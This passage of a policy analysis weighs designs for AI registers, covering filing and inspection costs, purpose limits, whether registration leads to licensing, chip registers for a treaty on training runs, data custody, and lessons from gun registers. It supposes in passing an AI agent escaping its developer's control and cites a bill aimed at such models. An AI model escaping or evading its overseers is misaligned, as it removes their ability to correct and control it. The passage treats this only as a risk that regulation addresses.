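EIA's proposed survey of factories is a reasonable guide to the time and money an energy form would take. EIA estimated that 4,500 respondents would together spend 8,484 hours and $805,895 on the survey each year, according to PRIA's *EIA Rolls Out Annual Factory Energy Use Survey* (2026). That is about 1.9 hours per respondent, at $95 an hour.

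The other inputs are assumptions. An hour of a developer's staff time costs $200, and an official costs $200,000 a year with overheads. Ten companies have 20 models each and review every entry twice a year, the frequency McKernon and colleagues recommend. An inspection takes 11 working days, the average for a chemical plant, and an inspector works 220 days a year. There seems to be no public count of American sites above 50 megawatts, so the table uses 300 as an estimate.

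| Register | Filing cost | Running cost | Checking cost | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies, names and contacts | 10 × 1 × 20 hours × $200 = $40,000 | 1 official, $0.2 million | 1 official, $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 200 models | 10 × 40 × 40 hours × $200 = $3.2 million | 10 officials, $2 million | A visit for each model, $2 million | $7.2 million |
| 300 sites, energy only | 300 × 1 × 1.9 hours × $95 = $54,000 | 3 officials, $0.6 million | 1 official with utility records, $0.2 million | $0.9 million |
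| 300 sites, with who uses the chips and for what | 300 × 4 × 20 hours × $200 = $4.8 million | 10 officials, $2 million | A visit to each site, $3 million | $9.8 million |

The hours per filing are the least reliable inputs to this estimate. The model register would take each company 1,600 hours a year, almost five times the average implied by BIS's 2024 estimate. Using BIS's figure would lower the total to about $4.7 million. The estimate could also be too low, as Canada's gun programme cost nearly nine times its first estimate before fees. If the model register overran by as much, it would cost about $65 million a year. Split equally among ten companies, that would be 1.3% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, and much less for the others.

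Cost is therefore a weak objection to a broad register for large developers but a better one for small developers. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects. Each model in the table costs its developer $16,000 a year in paperwork. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $139 million, so a year's paperwork adds about 0.01%. A run of 10^23 operations costs about $139,000, so the same paperwork adds 12%.

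Waiting for approval could cost a developer far more than filing. Renting 25,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $1.2 million a day, so a 30-day wait for an official's answer before training would cost $36 million if the chips sat idle, five times the yearly cost of the whole model register. The developer could avoid some of that cost by using the chips for other work. A notification involves no wait, which is probably the biggest practical difference for developers between a register and a licence.

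### The case for naming the purposes

Supporters of a narrow register say that it costs less. This is true if each extra purpose requires more information or more filers, as when Canada's gun register collected detailed descriptions of guns for investigators. But limiting how the information is used, without reducing what is collected, saves almost nothing. When carmakers began using vehicle registers for recalls, for example, the registers gained new users but didn't need more data.

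They also expect more honest filing, for three reasons:

1. Developers worry that someone will use their filings against them.
2. They therefore leave out whatever could hurt them.
3. A legal limit on use would reassure them enough to change what they write.

The worry and the omissions are plausible, but the best recent evidence is a drop in immigrants' tax filing at some clinics, and immigrants are in a very different position from AI companies. Let *p* be the chance that a candid answer reaches someone who uses it against the company, and *L* the resulting loss. Let *q* be the chance that officials discover an omission, and *F* the fine. The company can expect to lose less by answering candidly only if *p* × *L* is less than *q* × *F*.

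Suppose officials discover one omission in ten and fine the company $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation. An omission then costs the company $100,000 on average. If a candid account of a failed safety test could lead to a lawsuit costing $50 million, the company will write it only if the chance of that lawsuit is below 0.2%. A purpose limit lowers that chance, but officials can also raise the fine or discover more omissions. With a fine of $15 million, the company would be candid as long as the chance of the lawsuit was below 3%.

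Companies have more reason to trust some purpose limits than others. The IRS broke a strict rule about which agencies could see tax data, so a company has some reason to doubt a similar rule for an AI register. It can rely more on a rule that bars its filing from being used as evidence against it, like the one in the machine-gun law, because a judge would apply that rule in the company's own case. Purpose limits matter little for a form that asks only for names and addresses, because there is little to withhold.

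Naming a purpose can make a register easier or harder to defend in court. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may demand reports from a company if the agency has the authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. Relevance is easier to show when the register has a named purpose. But a single purpose can disappear, as the silencer register's did when Congress cut the tax on silencers to zero. Drafters would be safer naming several purposes, each sufficient to justify the register alone.

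The last argument for a limit is that it reduces leaks and political misuse. Each new purpose usually adds an office that can read the data, and the risk of a breach grows quickly with the number of offices. If, for illustration, each office has an independent 2% chance of a breach in any year, the yearly chance of at least one breach is 2% for one office and 18% for ten. Over five years, ten offices would have a 64% chance. In the Federal Register, BIS called the information it planned to collect extremely sensitive and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

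Limiting a register to named purposes is less effective against political misuse, because the office entitled to read the data may be the one misusing it. An administration that disliked a developer could repeatedly send it safety questions while staying within the named purpose. Confidentiality rules can also let the official they should restrain decide when to disclose the data. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could have published BIS's data by deciding that keeping it secret was contrary to the national defence.

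### The case for a broad purpose

Supporters of a broad register argue that nobody yet knows which risks will matter, and the past two years support them. BIS's 2024 draft named weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models among its subjects, but not the use of AI to do AI research, which now worries many people in the field. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes confidential quarterly reports on that use, with material changes reported within four business days. Fist and colleagues describe a June 2026 bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would cover some internal models able to speed up AI research without prompting.

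Officials need the power to ask new questions quickly when unforeseen risks arise, but that doesn't mean the register should have a broad purpose. If nobody thought to ask about automated research in 2024, a broad purpose would have let officials reuse the answers to other questions, none of which would have covered it. BIS's 2024 draft included a power to ask new questions. A law could keep that power and still restrict who may read the answers.

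Slow collection is a more serious problem. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there is still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. EIA has been faster, but it will still take about a year to go from the senators' request to its first compulsory survey. If an agent escaped tomorrow, officials couldn't wait that long for data on who runs similar agents.

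The Bureau of Industry and Security sent its first survey to AI developers 88 days after Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI. It could do this because it already had the legal power to survey industry and knew roughly which companies to ask. American law also lets an agency collect information in an emergency for up to 180 days without the usual public comment, if the White House budget office agrees. Collecting information again is slow when there are thousands of filers, or when officials don't know who the filers are or have no power to ask them. A list of developers and a standing power to question them would avoid all three problems at a fraction of the cost of a broad register.

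Another argument for a single register is that it could cost less than several. Separate registers of companies, models and sites (with the longer site form) would cost about $17.4 million a year on the assumptions above, including $4.2 million to run them. If a single office could run all three for $2.5 million, it would save $1.7 million, or about 10% of the total. Developers would still fill in nearly the same number of fields, and inspectors would make the same visits.

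Companies would save more if governments accepted each other's forms. If New York, Washington and Brussels each required a different format for the model filing, ten companies would spend up to $9.6 million a year on it instead of $3.2 million. McKernon and colleagues recommend mutual recognition for this reason. But all three governments would then rely on the same filing, so each would need to trust the others' confidentiality rules.

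### Whether registration leads to licensing

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), the best-known proposal for an AI register, openly discusses what might follow registration. Developers would confidentially report the size, training methods, training data and known abilities of their largest models to a secure government office, but would not hand over the models themselves. The proposal would also ban deploying or using an unregistered model.

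Hadfield and colleagues would use the register for several of the purposes in the table, including identifying developers and enforcing export controls and weapons laws. They also expect it to reveal companies that try to avoid registering, which the police could then examine more closely. They say the register need not impose other duties for now, but call it an "important foundational step" wherever policymakers later want licences.

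Their version is already closer to a licence than they suggest, because it would let officials strike a model off the register if its developer's disclosures were "inadequate or deceptive". Nobody could use an unregistered model, so an official who judged a disclosure inadequate could take the model off the market, which is much of the power of a licensing official. A drafter could avoid this by letting officials remove an entry only for a false statement, and only after a judge agreed.

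McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues rule out licensing requirements and mandatory standards within the register. They want it to hold only information that clearly serves its goals, and say it isn't a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But one of those goals is to help governments develop new regulation, and their examples of later uses include licences, limits on who may use a model and pauses in development. Almost any fact about a model might help with that goal, so restricting the register to its goals would hardly limit it.

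Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues were more sceptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), an essay on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that such proposals often don't fit the harms they are meant to prevent, and that goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy can't all be met at once. They also doubt that officials can define AI without covering nearly all software, or that the government has the institutions and technical standards it would need. Cuéllar, who had called for a national register months earlier, was a co-author.

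New York's compute threshold addresses the worry about definitions reasonably well, because ordinary software falls far below it. The worry about mismatched goals applies more strongly to a register meant to serve all seven purposes.

Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, argued in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that inventors shouldn't need officials' approval in advance. Someone who agrees with him has reason to distrust a register, because it could give officials a list of whom to license, make licensing easier, and create an office with an interest in expanding its role. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, instead welcomes the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in September as a path towards self-regulation.

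The argument against registers is weakest where it assumes that a list would make licensing much easier. Officials hardly need a list to license ten well-known companies, and developers that want a licence will identify themselves when they apply. In November 2026 members of Congress proposed that a government office approve advanced models before release, although there was no federal register. Incidents and elections probably influence whether licensing happens more than a $0.4 million list of names does. An office with a staff and a budget has an interest in growing, but DIGIT exists to read incident reports and safety plans and would exist without its register.

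Legislators can also restrict the later power directly. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it had an interest in a high bar. But such a court requirement would restrain officials whether or not they had a register.

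### Chip registers for a treaty

A limit or pause on training would need the most information of any purpose in the table. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would regularly save small pieces of evidence about the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips and compare this evidence with the developer's record of the run. The method fails if a country can hide chips from the sample, so Shavit also proposes tracking who buys them.

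A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, would go much further. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips cost about half a million dollars. They would take two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations, which helps explain why the monitoring threshold is so low. Many universities and medium-sized companies own clusters of that size, so the register would probably have thousands of entries.

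Governments that wanted the option of a pause would need to start recording chips well before they used it, because owners who hear that a pause is coming have time to move their chips. This is a strong reason to collect chip data early, but it doesn't support leaving the purpose open. If officials built a chip list for export control and quietly kept it for a future pause, chip owners would have good reason to feel deceived, as California's SKS owners did. The list would also work badly for a pause, since a list of exported chips leaves out most of those that American developers use. A legislator who wants the option of a pause should name it as a purpose and defend it.

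### Designs in between

A small core record would hold the names, owners and contacts that New York already collects, along with an engineer's phone number. Officials could require answers to follow-up questions within perhaps a week. The contacts might have helped during the break-in at Hugging Face, but officials would have had no warning of September's incident in a training run unless they had thought to ask. This design therefore depends on officials knowing what to ask, and New York's office has only just begun hiring.

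Legislators could also require a new law for each extra use of the register. This worked for Germany's lorry toll. New York couldn't use such a rule to keep out a federal agency with its own power to demand records, as Oregon found. Congress could, although a later Congress might repeal the rule. The main drawback is delay, because a legislature may take months to approve a use that everyone supports. A judge could approve individual urgent requests in the meantime. Developers, who can afford to litigate, should also have a right to sue if officials break the rule.

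A sunset date can apply to the duty or to the data. The chemical-plant programme's date applied to the duty, and one senator was able to end the whole programme. Congress could prevent this by letting the duty continue for a fixed period after the date while it considers a replacement.

Deleting data on a schedule gives stronger protection, but officials lose records they may need later. The FBI must destroy its records of approved gun purchases within 24 hours. Before this rule took effect, the Government Accountability Office studied 235 attempts to recover guns from people whom the FBI had wrongly approved. In 228 of them, officials had relied on records that a next-day rule would already have destroyed. For an AI register, deletion seems most suitable for descriptions of security measures, which go out of date anyway, and the register can keep company names.

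Separate custody prevents any single office from opening the sensitive part of the record. Officials could encrypt it and divide the key among five bodies so that any three of them can read it together, but no fewer can. If each body has a 2% chance of a breach in a year and the breaches are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three parts that year is about 1 in 13,000. A president could still order three federal agencies to cooperate, so some of the five should be courts or state governments. Getting three bodies to agree also takes time, which makes this a poor way to store emergency contacts.

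A simpler form of custody leaves the sensitive file with the developer, as New York does with unredacted safety documents. The developer might then rewrite the file after an accident. To make any change detectable, it could send the register a digital fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the contents. If anyone later changed a single word, the fingerprint would no longer match, so the developer couldn't pass off a revised file as the original. Anyone who stole the fingerprint would learn nothing about the file. The method costs almost nothing, but it can't show that the file was true when the developer wrote it.

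### Where the comparison with guns fails

Gun registers are the best-documented example of a register with disputed purposes, but three differences limit what they can show about AI. The most obvious is the number of filers. The volume of filings caused much of the trouble with Canada's gun register, whereas an office with ten filers can phone each one about an unclear form.

A register with so few filers also has drawbacks. A gun register that covers 90% of guns can still help police with many crimes, but if an AI register misses one developer in ten, that developer may be the one that matters most. A stolen register of ten developers' security measures could be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, whereas a stolen gun register reveals a little about each of many households. Ten companies are also too few for the statistical comparisons researchers have attempted with gun laws,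 so nobody is likely to measure whether an AI register prevents harm.

The filers are also companies, not private citizens. A hunter who registers a rifle tells the state what he keeps at home, and may fear that officials will confiscate it. A large developer is already publicly known, and its lawyers regularly deal with regulators. Companies can't raise the self-incrimination defence that undermined the early machine-gun register.

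Companies have some protection against searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because owners had no chance to challenge an inspection before a neutral decision-maker first. An AI law that let officials read a developer's internal logs without warning could have the same defect. The owners and contacts listed on New York's form are individuals, and their privacy deserves the same care as a gun owner's.

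Finally, Americans have a constitutional right to own guns, so courts review whether gun registers violate it. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld Washington, DC's registration of handguns and long guns, but struck down a rule that owners register again every three years. New York requires AI developers to renew their registration every two years, but they could not challenge this on the same ground because there is no constitutional right to own a large model.

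Developers may still have a free-speech argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X, the social media company, against a California law that required it to report how it defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the law compelled X to express opinions on contested questions. A register of developers' names and addresses should survive such a challenge because it records plain facts, but a duty to publish an opinion about how dangerous one's own model is would be easier to challenge.
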